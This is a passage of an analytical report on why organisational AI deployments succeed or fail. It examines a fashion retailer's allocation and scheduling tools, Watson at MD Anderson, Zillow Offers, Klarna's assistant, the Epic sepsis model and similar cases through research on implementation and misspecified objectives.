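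Vendraminelli, Narayanan and Karunakaran (2024), in *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, studied AI developers at a multinational fashion company, which they call Weave, from October 2019 to December 2023. One researcher spent about 500 hours observing two projects, joining the developers' meetings, reading their internal messages and accompanying them on shop visits. The researchers also held 31 interviews, some without the developers present. The same developers worked on both projects, but one project succeeded and the other failed.

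Weave's developers reported directly to the chief operating officer, so they didn't have to compete with other departments for money, but they couldn't make anyone in those departments talk to them. Their instructions were usually broad, such as to improve a particular measure, and they had to find out for themselves what to build.

In the first project, Weave wanted to send the right products to the right shops. Each week it distributed about 5,000 products among roughly 180 North American shops, and some shops received too much stock while others ran out. The head of supply chain explained the process and introduced the developers to the head of allocators. The ten allocators decided what each shop received, and their boss told them to make time for interviews.

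The developers had assumed that stock problems came from the allocators' decisions, but soon found that the allocators were working around bad sales forecasts. The allocators overrode the software's figures whenever they thought they knew better, and one told the developers that with perfect forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore". So the developers replaced the forecasting method, a weighted average of past sales, with a neural network, but did not change the screen the allocators used. In summer 2021 they gave the new version to a few allocators, whose decisions measurably improved. By early 2022 all the allocators had it.

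The second project began in July 2021. Executives wanted a tool to improve "retail productivity", the ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll, by helping shops schedule their staff. The developers started with the finance managers who tracked this ratio. These managers had noticed that shops with similar sales could have very different payroll costs, and suspected that some store managers lacked the skill to schedule well.

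The developers could not interview all of the roughly 180 store managers, so they sorted the shops into nine groups and picked one from each. To reach a store manager, they had to go through a regional manager and then one of 36 district managers. They reached five of the nine. In Los Angeles they waited nearly half an hour and saw only an assistant, because the store manager was busy changing the window displays.

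Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to three conditions: whether jurisdiction over a task is clear, whether the task is central, and whether it is uniform. Jurisdiction is clear when one group controls the task and answers to one chain of command. A task is central when it is the core of someone's job, and uniform when everyone does it in much the same way.

| | Allocating products | Scheduling shop staff |
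|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Ten allocators decided, under one boss | Store, district and finance managers all claimed a say |
| Centrality | The allocators' main task | Eighth of eleven tasks on a store manager's list |
| Uniformity | Much the same for every product | Varied with the shop's size, its customers and the manager's experience |

Each condition affects what developers can learn. When jurisdiction is clear, they know whom to ask, and somebody can order those people to cooperate. When a task is central, the people who do it want the tool to be good. The allocators, for example, kept offering suggestions. When a task is uniform, a few interviews are enough. One developer said talking to one allocator was like talking to another, but the smallest shops had two people working at a time and the largest had more than seventy on their staff lists.

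### Why the scheduling tool failed

The finance department already had a tool for controlling payroll, a spreadsheet called the Census model. Store managers entered a sales forecast and received the maximum number of staff hours they could schedule. A district manager told the developers this was the normal procedure, but in the shops the developers found that few managers followed it. One had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the limit was 1,814. Another typed in numbers until the spreadsheet showed the payroll target of 5% of sales.

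Many managers said the spreadsheet underestimated the staff they needed, and some had agreed with their district managers that they could ignore it. The managers making the schedules cared most about the morale of their experienced full-time staff, and nearly always gave them 40 hours a week, though their contracts allowed 30 to 40. District managers wanted schedules to follow the number of customers coming in, and finance managers wanted a lower ratio of payroll to sales.

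The developers thought the finance managers' measure, payroll as a percentage of sales, had cause and effect backwards, because a shop's sales partly depend on how many people are serving customers. Suppose a shop spends $5,000 a week on staff and sells $100,000 of goods that cost it $50,000. If it cuts payroll to $4,000 and sales fall to $90,000, payroll drops from 5% to 4.4% of sales. The measure improves, but the shop has saved $1,000 in wages and lost $5,000 in gross profit on the lost sales.

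After nearly a year the developers had several proposals and no agreement. Under pressure to finish, they chose the finance managers' measure, mainly because that team had been the most involved and would be the easiest to satisfy. They built a tool that classified shops by past payroll performance so that finance could adjust each shop's target, and tried it in twenty shops. The tool had no effect on revenue or costs compared with a control group, and store managers seemed to ignore it. In November 2023 Weave stopped the work and began looking for a scheduling product to buy.

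Store managers would have ignored the targets even if the model had classified the shops perfectly, so the project failed because of its objective, its fit with the organisation, or both.

Poor organisational fit explains the trial's result. Finance managers received the tool's output, but store managers made the schedules and already had ways round the previous target. The trial cannot show whether the objective was wrong, because nobody acted on it, and even a sensible target would have had no effect if the managers had ignored it.

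Weave's project failed because of both its objective and its organisation, and correcting either one alone would probably not have been enough. If the company had only forced store managers to obey the new targets, the payroll ratio would probably have improved, but the shops might have lost sales. If it had only changed the objective, for example to forecasts of customer numbers, the tool would still have reached managers who mostly copied last week's schedule.

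Both faults arose because Weave had not decided what a good schedule was. Vendraminelli and colleagues describe this mainly as a difficulty in gathering knowledge scattered among many people. That was part of the problem, since the developers never knew whether five managers were typical of 180. But by the end they could state what each of the three groups wanted, and the groups wanted different things, so no brief could have matched everyone's intent. The developers could not have learned from more interviews which group should prevail, because that choice had to be made by someone with authority over all three.

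In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025), Karunakaran recommends that companies require staff to answer developers within a set time and appoint go-betweens to carry knowledge between departments. Both would have brought the developers to the store managers sooner. The article also suggests a smaller project aimed at the ten or twenty worst-performing stores, which would have reduced the variation between stores. None of these would have settled the dispute over what to optimise. Nor would buying a product, because somebody would still have to set the software's goal.

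By December 2023, however, Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. The researchers infer that executives thought the accurate forecasts had made the rest unnecessary. Some earlier studies found that experts withhold knowledge from developers who threaten the core of their work, but the allocators helped willingly, apparently because they expected to get a better tool for themselves. Staff elsewhere in the company may be more guarded next time, so a fourth condition may be what happened to the people who helped before.

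### What an observer sees, and what one company can show

An interview after the scheduling project ended would probably not have revealed that the developers expected the tool to fail before they launched it, or that they chose its objective largely to please one department. An executive surveyed a month after the cancellation might well have said, correctly, that store managers had not adopted the tool, and a developer might have blamed the vague brief, also correctly.

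The developers sat beside store managers, looked at their screens, and also learned that the managers filled in the Census spreadsheet because finance expected it and then scheduled as they liked. A usage log would have shown regular use of a tool that had little influence on anyone's decisions, and the district manager's description of the official procedure would have been equally misleading.

An observer's viewpoint can also shape the findings. The head of data science sponsored the researcher, and the developers treated him as part of their team. He spent most of his time with them and interviewed only five store managers, so his account of why store managers ignored the tool rests on far less evidence than his account of how the developers built it.

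Comparing the two projects also cannot separate the effects of the three conditions, because the allocation project had all of them and the scheduling project had none. Clear jurisdiction might matter a great deal and uniformity hardly at all. The projects also differed in other ways that might explain much of the allocation project's success. Its developers could test their forecasts against past sales before anyone used them, whereas a schedule has no right answer to test against. The new forecasts also appeared on a screen that allocators already used, so nobody had to change how they worked.

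However, using the same developers strengthens the design because it rules out differences in skill between teams. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, since the failure came second, when the team had more experience.

Studies of many projects can show whether a pattern recurs, though usually with less detail about each. Hopf, Müller and colleagues studied 55 AI projects and traced many of the difficulties to a tension between seeing data science as a craft and seeing it as mechanical work. A manager who sees it as mechanical will expect a fixed schedule and a predictable result, much like the leaders RAND's interviewees described, who wanted models in weeks. The three conditions at Weave would be easy to test across a similar number of projects, because a company can assess all of them before a project starts.

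Neither tool at Weave used generative AI. With a language model, the developers could have shown store managers a rough scheduling assistant within days and learned much sooner that the managers did not want payroll targets. But somebody would still have had to tell the assistant what makes a good schedule, and the finance, district and store managers would each have given it different instructions.

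## Case histories of abandoned and reversed AI deployments

Weave was able to stop its scheduling project quietly, and outsiders know about it only because a researcher was there. Other organisations have had to explain an AI failure in public, to auditors, shareholders, a court or a trade union. Their explanations usually record what a project cost and who ended it, but include much less about whether the AI did its job. They also tend to come from people with a reason to blame one cause rather than another.

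The oldest well-known cases, IBM's Watson, Zillow's house-buying business and a car part at General Motors, began before ChatGPT. Their technology is outdated, and current models read medical notes far better than Watson did. The cases are still useful for studying how organisations set goals and respond to disappointing results.

### Whether the system worked at all

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that policymakers, journalists and researchers too readily assume that an AI system does what its seller claims. People then debate whether the system is fair or whether staff will accept it, when it may not work. The paper sorts publicly reported failures into four groups.

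| Group | Kinds of failure | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Impossible in principle, or in practice | It claims to tell from the wording whether a supplier is honest |
| Engineering failures | Faulty design, faulty implementation, missing safety features | It skips pages it cannot read and gives no warning |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, unexpected interactions | It passed its tests on typed contracts and now receives scans |
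| Communication failures | Overstated or misrepresented abilities | The seller quotes 99% accuracy from a test on its own sample contracts |

"Not working" here covers more than capability limits. It includes design failures, such as training a good model on a badly chosen target, which this report earlier called a misspecified objective. Because the cases come from public reports of things going wrong, they show that broken systems reach real users but not how often this happens.

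Anyone who blames the organisation for a failed pilot should first have evidence that the system worked on that organisation's own cases. Few of the famous case histories include such evidence.

### Watson at MD Anderson

In June 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a University of Texas hospital in Houston, signed a contract with IBM to build the Oncology Expert Advisor. It would use Watson, the question-answering system that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before, to suggest treatments based on patients' records and the medical literature. The system was meant to let cancer doctors elsewhere match MD Anderson's standard of care.

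According to CIO, MD Anderson spent more than four years and $62 million on its IBM Watson project, with almost $40 million going to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC. The first IBM contract was worth $2.4 million, as Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* notes, but the hospital extended it 12 times. The project began with one group of blood disorders, added five more types of leukaemia after eight months and added lung cancer two years later. By September 2016 no doctor was using the system in ordinary care, no other hospital had piloted it, and IBM had stopped supporting it.

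The public learned of this in early 2017 from a university audit. The auditors found that the hospital had made almost all the payments without board approval and, as DOTmed reports, that fees were consistently set just below the amount that would have required it. They examined only purchasing, and they warned readers not to take the report as an opinion on whether the system worked. An outside consultant was to review that separately.

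The surviving evidence on performance comes from the people who built the system. *Applying artificial intelligence to address the knowledge gaps in cancer care*, a paper by the MD Anderson and IBM team, reports that the system found 99.9% of the approved treatments for a patient and that 88% of its suggestions were correct. MM+M reports that an IBM spokesperson said the system agreed with experts 90% of the time and that MD Anderson could have deployed it. None of these figures measures whether the system helped doctors choose better treatments. A specialist usually knows the approved options for a common cancer and needs help choosing between them.

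Others thought the technology was not ready. The economist Shane Greenstein said the hospital had aimed at "the highest bar possible" with "an immature technology" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2021). Watson also had difficulty processing the hospital's new electronic records.

MD Anderson replaced its records system in 2016, and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with the new one. Without that link, no model could have advised on current patients, so the hospital could not start using the Advisor in late 2016. The missing link does not explain why the hospital had failed to start using it in earlier years, when the old records system was still in place.

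No one can now test whether the objective was wrong. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, conceded that goals had shifted so much that the original deliverables often became moot, and that incomplete records made it impossible to tell whether the project had met the revised ones. A project's stated task has to be fixed before anyone can compare it with the intent. The system could not have been useful without a change to the workflow, but we cannot tell from the record whether that change would have been enough.

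IBM had more success for a while with Watson for Oncology, a separate product it developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, but that too is now discontinued. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of the product in five countries. Agreement between its advice and the decisions of hospitals' own cancer teams ranged from 23% to 96%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and in places with limited access to the recommended drugs. If a doctor rejects a treatment because the hospital cannot obtain it, the agreement score falls even if the advice is medically sound.

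### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, is known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying homes itself, starting with small pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas (Fortune, 2022). An owner could ask for a cash offer, and Zillow would buy the home, renovate it lightly and resell it. Zillow has not published the pilots' results, but its chief executive, Rich Barton, then told investors that the business could bring in up to $20 billion a year within three to five years.

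Zillow Group closed its home-buying division, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. It had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for, and it wrote down their value by $304 million. It also forecast up to $265 million of further losses and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow later reported that the division had lost $881 million before tax that year.

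On the Zillow Group (2021) earnings call, Barton told investors that the business had always depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. This makes it unlikely that Zillow overlooked the difference between a home's current value and its later sale price, which would have been a textbook misspecified objective. That oversight is nonetheless a common explanation. Manning's *Why we need a new way to test AI opportunities*, the summary of a chapter in a business book, holds that the model was good at estimating current value but the business depended on the later price. The company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home, but its results swung from a gain of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

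On a $400,000 home, the target allowed an error of $8,000 either way, and the expected loss was $20,000 to $28,000. Barton blamed the pandemic and an unprecedented rise in prices, but added that it would be naive to assume such shocks would not recur. By his account, the cause was a capability limit, perhaps one that no model could overcome, because house prices six months ahead depend partly on events that have not happened yet. Raji and colleagues would call predicting those prices to within 2% a task that is impossible in practice.

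Zillow can lose money even if the market stands still and its model is right on average. Suppose the model has identical data on 100 houses, but half are worth $380,000 and half $420,000 because of things missing from the data, such as a noisy neighbour or a damp basement. The best estimate for each is $400,000. If Zillow offers that for every house, owners of the better houses refuse and owners of the worse ones accept, so Zillow loses $20,000 on every purchase.

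Economists call this adverse selection. The finance researchers Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru analysed it in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, a working paper from December 2020, nearly a year before Zillow withdrew. They found that companies making instant offers could profit only on homes that were easy to value and resell, because a fast offer leaves no time for careful inspection. About 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer accepted it, so those who accepted could easily have been mostly the ones whose homes Zillow had overvalued.

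An accuracy test on all houses would not reveal this problem. Zillow needed to test its forecasts on the houses whose owners accepted its offers, which are a different group from the houses in its database. Pilots in two cities could have provided this test if the company had compared its forecasts with the resale prices of the homes it bought there.

Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers instead. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington on whether they could sue as a group, summarises their allegations, which no court has yet tested at trial. They say Zillow launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its rivals, and that under the project purchasing managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a quarter. The company also cut what it paid contractors, many of whom then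 turned down its work, and a backlog of unrenovated homes built up.

If managers did add 7% to an accurate price, that alone would produce a loss as large as the worst one Zillow forecast for the fourth quarter, and a better model would have made little difference because people were overruling it. Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, reports a similar view from Seru, who said that Zillow had bid more than its model predicted for standard homes and had also bought unusual ones that were hard to value.

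The renovation backlog also contributed to the failure by making the model's task harder. A company that expects to resell a home in three months but takes six needs a price forecast twice as far ahead. Zillow said on 18 October 2021 that it had paused buying because of the backlog, but on 2 November it gave unpredictable prices as the main reason for closing its home-buying business.

Each of the three changes might have reduced the losses. The best evidence for a narrower objective is that the rivals in the working paper, which stuck to standard homes, made modest gross profits. But the study covered 2013 to 2018, when US house prices were rising. Opendoor, the largest rival, reported a net loss of about $1.4 billion for 2022, after prices had started to fall. Zillow might therefore have lost money later even if it had followed the model and bought only easy houses.

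The investors' lawsuit against Zillow may produce better evidence on how managers used the algorithm. An appeals court let the investors proceed as a group, and *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (Real Estate News, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Zillow had asked the Supreme Court to review that decision.

### The General Motors seat bracket

In May 2018 General Motors announced that it had worked with Autodesk, a design software company, on a new bracket for fastening a car seat. Engineers entered the loads the part had to bear and the points where it had to attach, and the software produced more than 150 possible shapes. The one they chose replaced eight components with a single 3D-printed piece of steel that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger.

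McClure and Gerdau (2026), in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, write that the bracket never entered production because GM's supply chain was built for stamped steel and could not make it. They conclude that the technology worked but the organization was not ready.

This account makes the case look purely like a problem of organisational fit, but it is only three sentences long, with no source cited beside it. GM's announcement called the bracket a proof of concept. If the company wanted to learn what the software could do, the project may have succeeded whether or not the bracket was ever used in a car. GM has not published what the project cost or why it went no further.

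Whether the technology worked also depends on which measures count. GM compared the new part's weight and strength with the old part's. But a car maker also needs hundreds of thousands of copies at a low price, and printing a metal part is much slower than stamping a simple one from sheet steel, which takes a press seconds. By that standard, the part the software designed did not meet all of a car maker's needs.

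Engineers can set manufacturing limits in such design software. A brief asking for the lightest bracket that existing presses could stamp would probably have produced a duller design that saved less weight, but GM could have used it. So the bracket could equally be a case of specification mismatch, in which nobody turned an obvious requirement into a constraint. GM could instead have changed its workflow by investing in metal printing, but that would have made sense only if many parts could share the cost. A more powerful design program given the same brief might have proposed a shape that was even harder to manufacture.

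### Klarna's customer-service assistant

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced the first month's results of an assistant built with OpenAI's models. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and done as much work as 700 full-time agents. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that problems took under two minutes to resolve instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

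In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost "seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor", and that the result was lower quality. The company began recruiting people to answer customers remotely on flexible hours, and Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human.

He clearly admits that the objective was misspecified, much as it is for the support desk that earns a better score by putting speed ahead of resolution. But his account is hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures. Besides cost and speed, Klarna had tracked satisfaction and repeat enquiries, which are much closer to what customers want, and both looked fine.

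They may be consistent because averages can hide poor service on difficult requests. If customers rate each conversation out of five, and the assistant takes mostly simple questions while human staff get a larger share of the hard ones, the assistant's average rating could be high even if it handles hard questions badly.

| | Rating on easy requests | Rating on hard requests | Share of requests that are hard | Average rating |
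|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4.4 | 2.5 | 10% | 4.21 |
| Human agents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 4.00 |

Klarna's assistant could have lower ratings than human agents on both kinds of request and still have a higher average, if it handles a larger share of the kind that customers rate more highly. Klarna has not published ratings by type of request, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. A low number of repeat enquiries can also mislead, since customers who give up do not write again.

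If the assistant handled hard requests badly, a better model might have handled them well, a corrected objective would have exposed the failures, and a quick route to a person would have limited the damage. Klarna kept the assistant and gave customers a quick route to a person. In November 2025 it said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had changed its mind about how many people to keep alongside the assistant, not abandoned AI for people as headlines claimed. It has not disclosed what the change cost.

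### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot in 2025 to answer customer calls. In July it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, and said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said calls were rising and the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

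On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. Staff could keep their roles, move to others or leave.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls should have raised doubts. Forty-five people on Australia's standard 38-hour week together work 1,710 hours. Taking 2,000 fewer calls would free that much time only if the average call took 51 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings, and some of the 45 may have done other work, but it has not published its calculation.

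Even a correct count of calls only approximates the work that remains. A bot that gives out opening hours and account balances removes the shortest calls, so a fifth fewer calls may mean only a tenth less work for staff. The bank could have found this out by keeping the jobs for a few months and measuring the hours staff spent on the phone.

The public record contains no figures on how often the bot answered correctly, so it is unclear whether better technology would have helped. Calls might have risen because the bot left customers unsatisfied, or for unrelated reasons such as a change in interest rates. To tell which, the bank would have needed to send some callers to the bot at random and compare how often they and the other callers rang back.

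The staffing decision clearly failed, and taking the steps in a more cautious order would have prevented that. The bot may have been adequate. The financial cost of the reversal is unknown, and staff also suffered, since they spent weeks believing they had lost their jobs.

### Why well-known cases are a biased sample

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Zillow is a listed company and had to report its losses. MD Anderson belongs to a public university with auditors, and Commonwealth Bank's staff had a union that could take the matter to a tribunal. A private company with no union could make the same mistakes without the public finding out. Surveys count some of the less publicised withdrawals, but without enough detail to show why they happened.

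Large losses attract attention whatever their cause. Zillow bought billions of dollars' worth of houses, so modest forecasting errors led to large losses. A company might never notice errors of the same size in an AI tool that drafts letters. Well-known cases therefore overrepresent systems that spend money or replace staff, and underrepresent tools that people try briefly and stop using.

The explanations for these decisions come largely from people and organisations with money or reputations at stake. IBM called the Oncology Expert Advisor a success, while the hospital that stopped using it had to justify the $62 million it had spent. Blaming unpredictable prices reflects better on Zillow's executives than admitting they overbid, while the investors suing them have an incentive to blame the executives. Siemiatkowski's admission that Klarna gave too much weight to cost is more believable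 because it was unflattering, although it also reassured customers and came a few months before the company sold shares in New York.

A project's outcome can also change after its failure is reported. MD Anderson put its project on hold and then invited other contractors to bid for the work. A list of failures compiled in 2021 would have recorded Zillow's instant cash offers as discontinued, but in August 2022 Zillow agreed with Opendoor to let owners request them through its site again, with Opendoor buying the homes and carrying the risk.

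## Trials of medical AI in clinics and the methods of implementation science

None of the organisations in these case histories has published a comparison between people who had the AI and similar people who did not. Clinical researchers make such comparisons routinely, and they have now studied several AI systems in working hospitals and clinics. They can also draw on implementation science, the study of how proven methods are adopted or fail to be adopted. Its central distinction is between whether a method works and whether people use it well.

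Suppose an alert system would prevent 40% of prescribing errors if doctors saw and followed every alert. If they see three-quarters of the alerts and follow half of those, it prevents 15%. A much weaker system could also prevent 15% if doctors followed every alert. Researchers who counted only errors could not tell whether a hospital needed a better model or a better way of getting alerts to its doctors.

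### Measuring use separately from effect

In 2011 Enola Proctor and colleagues proposed eight outcomes for judging how well an organisation has put a method to use. *Implementation outcome instruments for use in physical healthcare settings* distinguishes these from outcomes for patients, such as symptoms, and for the service, such as efficiency or safety. The eight outcomes would apply equally well to the lawyers' contract tool.

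| Implementation outcome | Question for the contract tool |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | Do the lawyers find it satisfactory? |
| Adoption | How many have decided to try it? |
| Appropriateness | Do they think it suits their work and addresses a real problem? |
| Feasibility | Can the company run it with the systems and staff it has? |
| Fidelity | Do the lawyers use it as its designers intended? |
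| Implementation cost | What do setup, training and checking cost? |
| Penetration | What share of eligible contracts goes through it? |
| Sustainability | Is it still in ordinary use a year later? |

A poor score on one of these does not show the cause. The lawyers might dislike a tool because it misreads clauses or because it summarises what they already know, so somebody still has to check its accuracy separately.

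Researchers can use a hybrid design to measure both a tool's effect on patients and how much staff use it. In one version, they randomly assign some staff to get the tool, compare patients' results, and log how often staff act on its advice. In another, every clinic gets the tool and a randomly chosen group also gets coaching, so the study tests the coaching. A study with three groups (no tool, the tool alone, and the tool with coaching) would test both the tool and the coaching.

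Using the logs to compare staff within the group that has the tool can give misleading results. Doctors who follow alerts may make fewer errors than doctors who ignore them even if the alerts don't help, because careful doctors are more likely to follow alerts and less likely to make errors.

### Two frameworks for what gets in the way

The most widely used checklist of barriers is probably the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, or CFIR, which dates from 2009. Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues (2022), in *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback*, revised it after reviewing the literature and surveying researchers who had used it. It has five domains:

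- the innovation itself, including how complex it is and how good the evidence for it is
- the outer setting, such as laws, funding and outside pressure
- the inner setting, meaning the organisation's culture, structure and equipment
- the individuals involved, with their roles, needs and abilities
- the implementation process, such as planning, engaging staff and adapting the method

The second framework concentrates on technology. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, called it NASSS, for nonadoption, abandonment, and challenges to scale-up, spread and sustainability. It has seven domains, and an analyst rates each as simple, complicated or complex. As *Contextual Factors That Impact the Implementation of Patient Portals* explains, a complicated domain has many parts but is largely predictable, while the parts of a complex one interact unpredictably. The domains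 overlap with Heeks's model of gaps between design and reality, but NASSS also covers the illness and how the technology adapts over time.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed diabetic patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who might take weeks to reply. Google had a system that could read such photographs in minutes and was more than 90% accurate in tests. In 2020 Emma Beede and her colleagues at Google described what they saw when 11 clinics used it.

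The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken, so their pictures came out dim or blurred. Each picture also had to be uploaded to a remote server, and one clinic screened about half as many patients as usual on a day when its connection failed for two hours. The study's rules required patients with unusable pictures to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part.

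| NASSS domain | The eye-screening system | Possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A disease that specialists can recognise in photographs | Simple |
| Technology | Needs clear pictures and a steady connection | Complicated |
| Value proposition | Quick results for patients, extra work for nurses | Complicated |
| Adopters | Nurses who fit photography around other duties | Complicated |
| Organisation | Clinics with different rooms, equipment and routines | Complex |
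| Wider system | Few specialists, and long journeys to see them | Complex |
| Adaptation over time | Rules for unclear pictures that changed during the study | Complicated |

The researchers changed the rule on unusable pictures so that a specialist reviewed them alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. This changed the workflow, as darker rooms and better connections would have done. But a model that could read dim photographs would also have saved many of the screenings, so organisational fit only partly explains the problem.

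A later Thai trial makes a general limit on the system's capability unlikely. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022 that, among more than 7,600 patients at nine sites, the system caught about 91% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. Neither study had a control group that could show whether the system saved anyone's eyesight.

### What the Epic sepsis model learned to predict

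Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that gives hospital patients a regularly updated sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, many without checking it on their own patients.

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked a widely used sepsis prediction model using 38,455 hospital stays. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

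The researchers also found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He says Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although hospitals wanted it to find the patients whom clinicians were missing. This is a misspecified objective, like using health cost as a proxy for need.

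Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could raise the patient's score, and would learn nothing new from the resulting alert. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model's performance depended on such clues. They evaluated the same model three times, with different cut-off points, on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis.

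| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. Kamran and colleagues changed only which predictions they counted, not the model or the patients, so the fall comes from the timing. The fall probably makes the model look slightly worse than it was, because the researchers counted a lactate test, a blood test that helps to detect sepsis, as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis, though doctors order it for other reasons too. When they used only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the AUROC was 0.55, still close to guessing. *External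 validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Yet a randomised trial of the model in use found a benefit. Cheney reports in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* that MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran the trial in its emergency department with 598 patients. The trial randomised whether the staff treating a patient, including pharmacists, could see the alert. Case Western Reserve University reports that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

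The two sets of results may be compatible. An alert that only repeats what a doctor already suspects can still bring in a pharmacist and shorten the wait for the drug. The trial tested the alert and the staff's response to it as a package, so it cannot show how much the prediction contributed or whether a simple reminder would have done as well.

But the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

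The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital system tunes it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. It beat the old version at every site. Epic had changed the target, the type of model and the local tuning together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the better target. The researchers who replaced health cost with illness could measure the target's effect because they changed nothing else.

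Even the improved model raises many false alarms. If a hospital sets the threshold to catch 60% of cases, staff deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

The new model's score also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, without showing its predictions to clinicians. Across the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 under one standard definition (5,832 cases), 0.85 under another (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under a third (2,366 cases). Most of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and the model could easily rule out sepsis for them. Among patients admitted from the emergency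 department, the AUROC under the first definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, reports 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The lower figure is closer to what a nurse who has to answer every alert experiences.

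### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In February 2024 Penda gave these officers a language-model assistant that reviewed a patient's record when they pressed a button. The officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

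Penda's second version, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a field in the record. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. Penda arrived at this design through extensive trial and error. Early tests produced red alerts for missing details that Penda's clinicians do not normally record. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

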